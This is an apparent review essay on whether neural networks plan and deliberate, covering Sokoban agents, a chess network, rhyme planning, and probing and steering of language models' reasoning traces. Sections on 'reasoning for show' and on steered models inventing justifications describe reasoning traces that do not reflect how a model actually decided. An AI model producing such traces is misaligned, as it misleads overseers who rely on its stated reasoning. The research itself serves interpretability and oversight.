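Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The simplest probe uses only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer. It has 160 adjustable numbers, too few to solve the puzzle itself.

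These probes did far better than probes that received the board instead of the network's memory. Giving a probe the eight neighbouring squares as well barely helped, so the network seems to store each intended push at the square where it will happen.

If we draw the answers as arrows, they mostly form paths from boxes to targets. From one tick to the next, several paths grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the arrows first follow an obvious route that is blocked, then switch to a longer one that works. This suggests that the network evaluates its plans, but the evidence consists of selected examples.

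Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. During those ticks, the plans that the probes read predicted the agent's later actions more and more accurately. The plans probably improved too, because waiting helps the agent solve more levels, and this benefit appeared in training at about the same time as the readable plans. The more accurate predictions wouldn't be enough to show this, since a network settling on a bad plan would also become more predictable.

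In that experiment, the researchers imposed the wait. Taufeeque and colleagues cite earlier work in which a DRC network often paused for a few steps before acting, and its plan changed faster during the pauses. The agent loses 0.1 points with each step, so it had learned to give up points for time in which its plan could still change, which looks like suspended commitment.

### Making the agent take the long way

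To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route to a target. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then took vectors their probes had learned and added the one for "never" at squares on the short route, and one for a direction at the start of the long route. An attempt succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added vectors of similar size from untrained, random probes.

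| Layer changed | Agent's own path | Random probes | Box's path | Random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random probes varied widely, so some arbitrary disturbances also send the agent the long way. But the trained probes did much better on average, especially with the agent's own path.

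The agent's actions therefore depend on the plan in its memory, but this doesn't yet show that the plan depends on predicted consequences. Writing "never" on a route is like crossing a meeting out of a colleague's diary. She will miss the meeting, but not because she has considered what it would lead to. A better test would change what the network predicts about a route and leave the network to revise the plan. To do that, researchers need to know how the network builds a plan.

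### How the network extends and prunes a path

Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of this in another network of the same design, trained for 2 billion steps. Its memory has 96 channels, each with one number per square. The numbers in 59 of these channels, which the team calls path channels, stand for future movements. For example, a high number in a "push right" channel means the network will push a box on that square to the right.

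When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

Small grids of weights called kernels connect the channels. The network applies each kernel in the same way at every square and uses the kernels together to build a plan.

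1. Some kernels detect boxes and targets and activate path channels next to them.
2. Others extend the path. If "push right" is active at a square, they activate it at the next square to the right, where the box would land. Matching kernels extend paths backward from the targets, and weaker ones add turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop the path.
4. The extension kernels also carry these negative numbers back along the path and weaken the steps that led to the obstacle.
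5. The directions at each square suppress one another until the strongest is left.
6. Further channels pick out the direction at the agent's current square, which becomes its next move.

The extension kernels encode where a box in Sokoban goes when the agent pushes it, so they are part of a world model, although nobody designed one. When a path grows forward from a box, the network computes each position from the previous one while the real box stays still, so this counts as simulation. The part that grows backward from the target is more like the reasoning of Aristotle's doctor.

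In one large level, a path growing back from the target reached a junction where it could continue straight or turn. It went straight, because the kernels for straight paths are stronger, and later ran into a wall. Negative numbers spread from the wall back towards the junction and weakened the straight path, and a path that turned at the junction replaced it. The new path met the one coming from the box, which completed a correct plan.

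Taufeeque and colleagues then made the negative numbers at the wall positive. The bad path no longer faded, and the network planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated the test at points in 512 levels where part of a path had suddenly faded next to a negative number. Making the number positive stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant pushes, but in only 48.9% in channels for imminent pushes, perhaps because negative numbers there also come from competition between directions. This is the better kind of test because the researchers changed the result of following a path and the plan changed with it.

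### A reversible trial or a repair?

Arguably, the network never tries out options and only keeps repairing a single plan. Pruning removes only the path back to the junction. All the paths share the same channels, and the researchers found no separate copy of the board for each option. The planner in *WA-JEPA*, which also adjusts a single plan, was a borderline case.

But a search program also backtracks only to the last junction and keeps the moves that led there. In the large level, the turn was still available after the straight path failed, and the network switched to it. No box had moved, and the network receives the actual board again at every tick, so a failed path doesn't change its starting position.

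The network can also hold two alternatives at once. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections that let the directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. These results are hard to explain if the network only revises a single plan.

The researchers also tested how the network chooses between two routes that both work. They gave it two unfinished paths, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path. When they left three squares missing from the longer path and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter. It doesn't seem to add up the penalty for each route, although six extra pushes would lose it at least 0.6 points.

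Instead, the paths grow at the same time, each by about one square at a time, so the shorter one is usually completed first and chosen. Breadth-first search, a standard planning method, also finds the shortest route by extending all routes at the same rate until one reaches the goal. But this comparison is fair only if the paths start growing together, and the network's memory carries unfinished paths over from one move to the next, so one path can have a head start.

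Pruning a blocked path is therefore a reversible trial of an option that tests only whether the path gets through. The network meets the four conditions when it does this. Its choice between two open routes is weaker deliberation, because a head start for one route can decide the result.

The agent's predictions are fairly sound on puzzles like those it was trained on. Bush and colleagues give examples of the agent changing its plan when walls appear or disappear during a level, which an agent with stored routes couldn't do. On boards much larger than those used in training, the planned paths fade after 10 to 15 squares, though Taufeeque and colleagues extended them by strengthening the kernels. They also found that a small, apparently irrelevant change, such as moving the agent one square, sometimes changes which plan the agent chooses, and they can't explain why.

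Four more networks, trained separately, developed the same channels, kernels and competition. But all five share a design that suits a game where a push works the same way on every square. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC network that plays a small version of Pac-Man.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela normally combines a network with tree search, but its network plays well without the search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network has 15 layers and a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network didn't.

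In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should matter before either side has moved. Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on a slightly altered position with a different best move, copied the activations for one square into a run on the original position, and measured how much less likely the correct move became.

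In layer 10, patching the square where the player's follow-up move would land had an average effect equivalent to lowering the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, had an average effect equivalent to lowering it from 50% to about 37%. A probe predicted where the follow-up move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

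The researchers also found a connection, one number among about 1.5 million, that carries information from the square of the follow-up move to that of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this number to zero had an effect at least as large as lowering the correct move's probability from 50% to 18%.

These experiments followed only one line of play, so they couldn't show whether the network compares options. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good. Patching the square of one line's follow-up move often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move, as one would expect if the network weighs where each move leads.

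Cruz also found weaker signs of moves further ahead, up to the player's fourth, but says that he can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The opponent's replies are part of the difficulty. Probes find some information about them, but patching their squares has no clear direct effect unless one of the player's own moves lands there too. The network might work out each position from the one before, or it might recognise a familiar combination and where it ends. Only the first would be simulation as defined here. (The searchless player that Ruoss and colleagues built has a similar design, so it may look ahead in the same way, whatever that is.)

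The network can also look ahead without using what it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer chose the winning move but the final output was a different move. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles. Most of them required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

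Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safe play. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of steering raised the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%, although the network failed some puzzles it had solved before.

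The network's choice therefore depends partly on looking ahead. AlphaZero's search can correct a strong initial preference by running more simulations, but Leela's network must produce its answer after 15 layers. Its trials don't change the real board, so they are reversible in that sense, but nobody has shown that examining one line of play leaves the assessment of another unchanged. On current evidence, the case for deliberation is stronger for the Sokoban network.

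### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, which makes rhyme a good test of planning. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), the model represented "rabbit" before writing the second line. When Lindsey's team changed this representation, both the last word and the words leading up to it changed.

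Hanna and Ameisen build their definition of planning on this result. Under their definition, a model plans when an internal representation causes it to produce a particular later word and also shapes the preceding words so that the later word fits. Being able to predict the word from the activations isn't enough, because a probe can also predict the future output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and that model needs no plan.

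Researchers tested the Qwen-3 family of models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of the five model sizes whose internal workings they analysed, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably got "an" right. Switching off the features that represent "accountant" made the correct article less likely, and boosting them in smaller models corrected many errors. With rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom built the line to lead up to it.

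Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* that probes can be misleading. They studied couplets in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe one word later. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of cases. In every other model, the change had almost no effect, because the model still relied on the last word of the first line.

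In most of these models, the rhyme was readable at the line break but the model didn't use it there. The line break may just have picked up information from the word before it. The same caution applies to probes that detect whether a language model is about to use a tool. Even a probe that finds information the model uses may also pick up things that merely occur alongside it. Taufeeque and colleagues could redirect their Sokoban agent in 53.2% of cases by changing the channels for its own movement, but in only 20.7% by using a probe for that movement.

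The result for Gemma comes from only five pairs of prompts, with an error range of 48% to 78%. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) is more sceptical about open models, reporting that interventions had no effect at any line break and worked only at the last token of the prompt, right before the model's output. It also found that rhyme features were not concentrated at the line breaks. An earlier analysis in related code found rhyme features active at the last token, but only because it read activations from the wrong place in the network.

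Even the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku show only that the model settled on a word and then wrote towards it, which is a commitment like the plans Bratman described. They don't show that the model deliberated by trying out a line ending in "rabbit", comparing it with a line ending in another word, and choosing the better one. To show that, researchers would have to find the model's predictions about at least two possible lines, change one of those predictions, and see whether the model chooses a different rhyme.

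## Language models that write out their reasoning

In an example from *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), a user asks the language model Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool sets the volume. The model writes in its reasoning trace that the tool can change the volume but doesn't play music. It then tells the user that it can't play the song.

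This could be a small piece of deliberation. The model has at least two options, and before acting, it describes what calling the tool would do. The description can count as a simulation, since it can be wrong and writing it doesn't change the volume. But a model that had already decided to refuse could write the same text to explain its refusal. The trace is part of deliberating only if the model's choice depends on the prediction in it.

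### Reading the choice before the first word

Esakkiraja and colleagues looked for the choice of whether to call a tool inside two small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, with about 4 and 9 billion adjustable numbers. They gave the models requests and lists of tools from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Some requests needed one of the tools, and others should have been handled without one, for example because no tool fitted. They recorded whether the model called a tool, and trained probes to predict this from its activations at several points, starting just before the first token of the reasoning trace.

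They measured the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random request where the model called a tool than to a random request where it didn't. For example, if a probe gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three requests that led to a call, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that didn't, it ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly. Only the 0.4 and the 0.6 are in the wrong order, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

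Before the first token, the best probes scored above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. This early reading agreed more than 80% of the time with a reading at the end of the trace, and the later reading matched the model's decision almost perfectly.

These figures are less surprising than they sound, because a probe can succeed before the model has committed to anything. If a user asks for a song and the only tool listed controls the volume, the request and the list largely determine what a competent model will do, and the activations carry information about both. Someone who read only the request could often predict the decision too, as the waiter could with Hájek's diner.

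The probes' scores dropped about 5% of the way into the trace, then climbed back to nearly 1 by the end. The model may reopen the question when it starts to reason, but the drop could also come from which tokens the probe reads. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that probes that read a single token partway through a trace did little better than chance, while probes that combined all the tokens up to that point did well.

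How well a probe can predict a model's answer in advance also depends on the question. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five ordinary chat models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, that were prompted to reason in writing before answering yes-or-no questions. Before any reasoning, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.988 for every model when the question was whether a sentence about history contained an anachronism, but between 0.69 and 0.88 when it was whether a conclusion followed from its premises.

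Reasoning also helped most on the logic questions. When one model, Gemma 2 9B, wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 89.6% on logic, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms. The probes mostly succeeded on questions the model could have answered without writing out its reasoning.

### Pushing the choice

Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models to test whether the models use the information the probes detect. They averaged the activations from just before the trace for requests that led to a tool call, and subtracted the average for requests that didn't. Adding the resulting vector should push a model towards calling a tool, and subtracting it should push the model away. For each test, they chose 100 requests on which the unsteered model had made the opposite choice to the one they were steering it towards. The table gives the share of decisions that flipped at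 the strongest steering.

| Model and benchmark | Pushed away from a call | Pushed towards a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7 to 79%. As a control, the researchers steered with a vector of similar size from the unrelated task of telling true statements from false ones. It flipped no decisions, so the flips don't come merely from disturbing the network.

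The steered traces often justified the new decision. When the researchers steered Qwen3-4B towards a tool call in the "Baby Shark" example, it wrote that the tool adjusts the volume, that the user wanted music, and that the right action was therefore to set the volume to 100.

Two other language models sorted the steered responses into types. They agreed on 161 of the flips towards a tool call, and in 156 of these the steered model had invented support for the call or dismissed a reason against it. Of the 88 flips away from a tool call on which they agreed, only 4 involved invented support, and in most of the rest the model hesitated at length or wavered. One model that had been ready to search for a hair salon in Pleasanton wrote so much about whether it also needed the state that it gave up the search. The difference makes sense, because a doubt is enough to stop a model from calling a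 suitable tool, without the invented reason it needs to call an unsuitable one.

Cox and colleagues saw similar inventions. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the wrong answer the steering favoured. In other cases, the model's statements were true but its answer didn't follow from them. As a control, they steered with a random vector of the same size, at right angles to the probe's direction. It flipped up to about half the answers, as guessing would on yes-or-no questions, but the probe's vector flipped more. When they repeated the test on a model trained for reasoning, neither vector flipped many answers, so the results for ordinary chat models may not apply to reasoning models.

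Neither experiment shows that the state before the trace determines the choice. Both teams took their vector from activations before the trace but kept adding it while the model wrote, so it affected every sentence. A stricter test would change only the activations before the trace and then let the model reason without further intervention.

One comparison suggests that the reasoning trace influences the decision. The strongest steering flipped 26% to 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when it reasoned first, but only 18% to 29% when it responded without a trace. If the trace had no influence, steering should work about as well without it. The effect of steering may build up over the longer text.

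### Stopping the trace partway

A simpler experiment needs no access to the activations. The researcher cuts the trace off after a few sentences, makes the model answer immediately, and repeats this at later points to see when the answer changes.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, checked the model's answer after every sentence of its reasoning. Averaged over all their datasets, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. Stopping it when a probe indicated that the answer was stable saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by about 2%.

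The average combines very different rates across tasks. Qwen3-4B's answer changed in about 2% of cases when it had to pick a tool from a fixed set, compared with about 41% for multiple-choice questions and 81% for mathematics questions with numerical answers. On the mathematics questions, the answer changed about seven times per trace, but most of these changes lasted only a sentence or two. Excluding the brief changes left fewer than two per trace.

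In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) had two versions of an older model, Qwen 2.5, solve 200 school mathematics problems in writing, and asked for the answer after each step. The answer clearly developed as the models wrote out their reasoning.

| Steps written before stopping | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with 3 billion adjustable numbers | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 24% | 56% |
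| Correct with 7 billion | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 16% | 49% |

After the first step, each model could answer about 4% of the problems it eventually solved. For the others, the rest of the trace can't have been an explanation of an answer the model already had, unless the model had the answer in a form it couldn't yet output.

These findings are consistent with each other because the tasks differ. A model can't easily do four steps of arithmetic in a single pass through its layers, so it has to write down intermediate results and use them. It can often recognise at once that a request for the weather needs the weather tool. Of these tasks, picking a tool most resembles choosing an action, but the trace made the least difference there. Solving a school mathematics problem takes reasoning, but it doesn't require the model to compare courses of action.

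The 760 tokens after the last change are also weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Nobody can tell that a change was the last one until the trace has ended. When a robot checks its first choice and keeps it, this measure counts all the checking as coming after the decision, even though the robot was deliberating. The small loss of accuracy from stopping early suggests that such checks are seldom worth the extra tokens, but a system that wastes tokens on checking may still be deliberating.

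### Reasoning for show

Boppana and colleagues call a trace performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it weren't. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. At each point in a trace, they compared a probe, a forced answer, and the verdict of a monitor, another language model that read only the text so far. The monitor could also report that the text didn't yet indicate an answer.

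On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe could predict the final answer from the start, long before the monitor could. One question asked DeepSeek-R1 what people meant by the term "New World Order". Before the trace began, the probe gave one answer a probability above 90%. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four answers three times, but the probe's reading did not change.

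On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe began near chance, and its accuracy rose at about the same rate as the monitor's. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between these rates, where 0 means that the probe and monitor improve at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so some of that model's reasoning seems to be for show even on hard questions.

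DeepSeek-R1's reasoning trace mattered to its answer on a question about the programming language Python. The model first favored an answer that would have been right for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as it went through the options. At the 38th step, it identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's reading switched to another answer. Someone who had only the text or the activations from the first 37 steps would not have predicted the final choice.

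Most of the evidence for early decisions comes from small open models. Cox and colleagues tested models with up to 9 billion parameters, and Datta and colleagues tested models with up to about 30 billion. Boppana and colleagues used much larger ones, but none of these studies covers the strongest commercial models of 2026. Outside researchers can't attach a probe to a model whose developer keeps its internal numbers private.

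It isn't obvious whether stronger models would turn out to write more of their reasoning for show. When Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek models of different sizes, the largest model's answers to recall questions were readable earliest, presumably because it knew more of the answers. Stronger models may therefore write more for show on any given question. But people also give them harder questions, which even a strong model has to work out.

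### A leaning or a fixed answer

A model that leans towards an option early may still be deliberating, since the box robot's policy also favours an option before the robot simulates anything. If that policy is right in four rooms out of five, a robot that always checks will end up with its first preference 80% of the time. Agreement of just over 80% between early and late readings could therefore come from a model that checks good first guesses, but it could equally come from a model that never checks and a probe that is sometimes wrong.

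If nothing in the trace could have changed the choice, the model had committed before it began to compare options, and the fourth condition fails. As with a search program, this can be tested by changing the results and seeing whether the choice changes.

Cox and colleagues came close to doing this. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with either three dots or flawed reasoning that led to the opposite answer. The dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models seldom needed their reasoning. But on the anachronism questions, where a probe could read the answer almost perfectly in advance, the misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers. The early answer was therefore a strong leaning, but it wasn't yet a commitment by the definition used here, because contrary text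 could overturn it.

That doesn't settle the matter, because the researchers supplied the contrary text. When a model writes its own trace, its leaning can influence what it writes. Similarly, a hiring committee might base its decision on the candidates' references but read every reference in favour of the person it already likes. Stronger references for someone else would then make no difference. The steered model that made Messi a basketball player wrote reasoning to fit the answer it already favoured, then based its answer on that reasoning. In such cases the second condition fails, because the prediction depends on which option the model favours and not on what the option would lead to.

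Esakkiraja and colleagues produced this fault artificially, often with strong steering. Their experiments show that it can happen, but not how often a model's own leanings cause it. To measure that, a researcher could insert a relevant fact partway through an unsteered trace, such as that the chosen tool isn't working, and see whether the model takes it into account or explains it away.

Garcia also found that a model's answer can contradict the reasoning it has just read. He gave models finished reasoning in which every step was correct but the last line stated a wrong answer. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 repeated the wrong answer every time, and the 3-billion version did so in 63% of cases. The 3-billion version was no less likely to do so when it had written the reasoning itself. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a heading above the question, the 7-billion version almost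 always ignored it. The 32-billion version followed the wrong last line in only about 1% of cases. Small models thus tend to copy the nearest conclusion, so an error in the last line can lead them to a wrong answer even after a sound comparison.

### Text that stays in the context

A chess program restores the board before it tries another move, but a language model can't delete what it wrote about one plan before it considers the next. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so the model doesn't consider the second plan from the same state as the first. It can only disregard the earlier text, and it may not do that well. The trial is still reversible in its effects on the outside world, provided the model hasn't called a tool or run any code.

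Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested this by inserting unhelpful text at the start of a trace and letting the model continue. The inserted text was empty rambling, a solution to a different question, a solution to a slightly altered version of the question, or reasoning that contained mistakes. For example, the trace of a model asked to find a value of a polynomial might begin with thoughts about photosynthesis.

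When the researchers asked whether a text was helpful, models with 7 to 70 billion parameters recognised most kinds of unhelpful text, though they often missed mistakes. When the researchers inserted the same text into the models' own reasoning traces, the models did much worse on the original question and tended to continue with the irrelevant one. Adding the words "But wait, let me think again" helped a good deal with mistakes and with the full-length altered questions, but the models still did far worse than they did without the inserted text. In three model families, larger models were worse than smaller ones at recovering from short irrelevant openings.

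This resembles the restaurant chatbot that treats its own guess about cheeseburgers as information about the menu. The model seems to use the opening of its trace as evidence of what it should reason about. No model would normally start a polynomial problem by discussing photosynthesis, so the test may overstate how often this error occurs in practice.

Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, ran a fairer test by using a model's own mistakes. They collected traces in which a small model had got a competition mathematics problem wrong, kept the first 100 to 1,600 tokens of each, and had the same model continue from there 16 times. The longer the flawed opening, the less often the model reached the right answer, even with plenty of tokens left to change course. The researchers call this "tunnel vision" and argue that the first few tokens can lock a model into a bad line of thought.

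The result shows that mistakes tend to persist, but it is weaker evidence about the first few tokens. The researchers chose these openings because they had led to bad outcomes, and a longer opening is more likely to include the actual mistake. A model may also be harder to correct the longer it continues from a mistake, even if it could have recovered at any point.

Models often write as if they were reconsidering. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that 96% of the responses it analysed contained the word "wait" more than once, and that leaving out such words often made reasoning more efficient. A word this common is weak evidence that the model is reconsidering anything. Boppana and colleagues had a language model pick out steps where DeepSeek-R1 really seemed to backtrack, reconsider or realise something. On the recall questions, these made up 4.5% of steps in ordinary traces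 and 2.0% in traces where the probe had been confident throughout. This supports a link between such steps and real uncertainty, but a much looser one than the abstract's "almost exclusively" suggests. The researchers also found that the probe's reading sometimes shifted before the model wrote that it was reconsidering and sometimes afterwards, with no consistent order.

### Several traces at once

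If a model can't remove text it has written, it can instead start several reasoning traces from the same question, each generated without access to the others. Each trial then gets a clean start, as when a programmer tries each bug fix in a separate copy of a project. The simplest way to combine the traces is to take the most common final answer.

Wen and colleagues trained a model to write several separate traces and then read all of them before answering. With eight traces instead of one, accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 12.3% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 7.5% for one with 7 billion. The gains over a majority vote were only 4.3% and 2.0%, so most of the benefit came from making several attempts. The extra time was small because a chip can work on many traces at once. In a separate timing test, sixteen traces took less than twice as long as one.

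But a majority vote picks the most common answer without comparing the options. Suppose the box robot draws nine actions from its policy and takes the more common one. If each draw has a 0.7 probability of pushing east, the robot will push east about 90% of the time, so it will jam the box more often than it would with a single draw. Voting works in mathematics because correct solutions reach the same answer, while wrong ones often differ. If all the traces lean towards the same mistake, voting makes that mistake more likely.

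Separate traces can also be similar. *OPE* (2026) argues that overlap between paths limits how much a model can gain from exploring several in parallel and then combining them, and proposes guiding the paths with outlines. Eight traces that all try the same method are like eight simulations of the same push. For deliberation, it would be better to give each option its own trace, one for the push east and another for the walk round, and then compare the outcomes. A model that reads all its traces before answering could do this, although Wen and colleagues trained theirs to solve problems, not to weigh up actions.

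Branching from a partly written trace can work better than starting afresh. In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), a model writes one trace, then branches from a chosen point in it. Later branching points often led to substantially better traces than early ones, and the method matched ordinary parallel reasoning with 7% to 30% fewer tokens. These results fit poorly with the idea that the opening tokens usually ruin everything after them. They fit better with a comparison to a search program that returns to a promising junction and keeps the moves that led there.

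### Whether discarded options leave a record

Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026), in *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*, argue that a language model can't give a faithful account of its deliberation because its context doesn't record the options it rejected. Explaining a decision requires saying what was chosen, what was rejected and why, but when a model draws one token from its probabilities, the tokens it didn't draw leave no trace in the text. In their view, a longer context would hold more text but still none of the rejected options. They make this argument in favour of their own design, which stores information so that the system can later separate it exactly into its parts, and they report no experiment on introspection.

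They are right about single tokens. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" 0.45, and draws "yes", a reader of the text can't tell how close it was. But options are usually longer than a token, and traces often contain whole attempts that the model wrote out and abandoned. DeepSeek-R1's trace about Python includes the answer the model first favoured and its reason for switching, which was a difference between the two versions of the language. Because the text stays in the trace, it is hard for a model to put a bad idea aside, but readers can also see what the model considered.

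Such a record can still mislead because, as Chuma and colleagues point out, a trace need not match the computation behind it. The "New World Order" trace, for example, describes three rounds of comparison that changed nothing. An abandoned attempt in the text shows that the model wrote about an option, but only an experiment can show whether the model might have chosen it.

To deliberate, a system has to keep each result until it commits, but it doesn't need a lasting record. A chess program that deletes its whole search tree after it moves has still compared its options. A language model with a single trace keeps its results automatically, since everything it has written is still there when it answers. With several traces and a majority vote, the program keeps only the answers, so it can count how many traces rejected an option but can't tell why they rejected it.

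## Whether deliberation requires more

AlphaZero meets all four conditions, but many people would hesitate to say that it deliberates. They might think it would also have to be responsible for its moves, choose freely or consciously, understand reasons, or be able to question its goal. The opposite objection is that the conditions are too strict, because a person can weigh reasons without picturing any outcome.

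### Keshet's argument from responsibility

Keshet makes his argument about transformers, in five steps.

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it can bear commitments. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend is committed to that course of action, however bad it is, and we can blame her for it. Someone who hurts a friend during an epileptic seizure has no such commitment.
2. To bear commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality, meaning states that are about something for the agent itself. It must also be able to take its actions as its own. Someone who makes a promise knows what she has undertaken, and can later recognise that she broke it.
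3. This kind of agency amounts to free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformers have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to take actions as their own.
5. Transformers are therefore not morally responsible for anything.

Keshet mentions deliberation in his defence of step 3, where his example of free will is a person who weighs competing reasons and does what she judges best. In his defence of step 4, he claims that models don't deliberate, even with tree search. Steps 1, 3 and 5 themselves are about responsibility, so someone could accept them and still think a model deliberates. Step 2 is relevant to deliberation only if deliberating has to end in the kind of commitment Keshet describes, one the agent endorses and can answer for. The fourth condition requires much less, and a chess program can meet it without endorsing anything.

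Even for responsibility, step 2 is open to dispute. Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that the law holds corporations accountable although a corporation has no unified self. A court can fine a corporation or break it up. They suggest that the law could treat AI agents similarly. Keshet could reply that fining a company is different from blaming it morally.

Step 4 needs the most support. Keshet argues that training teaches a transformer how words go together but not what they mean. He draws on John Searle, who argued in 1980 that following rules for manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He also draws on Stevan Harnad, who argued that symbols defined only by other symbols get their meaning from outside interpreters. This argument doesn't obviously apply to the robot arm that V-JEPA 2-AC controls, because the system's world model learned from video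 of real arms and a new camera image can show that a prediction was wrong.

Functionalists would reject step 4 for a different reason. They hold that a state is a belief or an intention because of what causes it and what it causes within the system. Keshet answers that two systems can turn the same inputs into the same outputs without their states meaning anything to them. That is a good answer to someone who thinks only behaviour matters, but functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, discuss Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a database. A functionalist can deny that this machine thinks. Millière and Buckner add that language models aren't such machines, since they produce text that wasn't in their training data and can memorise only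 a limited amount.

Millière and Buckner also describe the "redescription fallacy", the mistake of inferring that a model can't reason because its developers trained it to predict the next token. Developers usually train the model further for other purposes, and a training objective doesn't fully describe what the trained system does. The Sokoban network learned only from rewards, for example, but researchers found that it extends and prunes paths. Keshet's remark that reasoning models remain "forms of statistical selection" may therefore be true without ruling out deliberation. He could still insist that no internal organisation gives a system states that mean something *to it*. But he allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physical, so he needs to explain which physical difference between brains and transformers matters. His main candidate is experience of the world through senses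 and movement.

Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it. On one common version, the process behind the action must respond to reasons, so that a good enough reason to do something else could have changed what the person did. Keshet accepts this and says that transformers fail the test because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. But a process can be statistical and still respond to reasons. Experiments that cut off, replace or steer reasoning traces suggest that models sometimes, but not always, respond to the results reached in the trace. Keshet's remaining objection is that a model never recognises a reason as a reason or makes the conclusion its own.

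### Sticking to a norm under pressure

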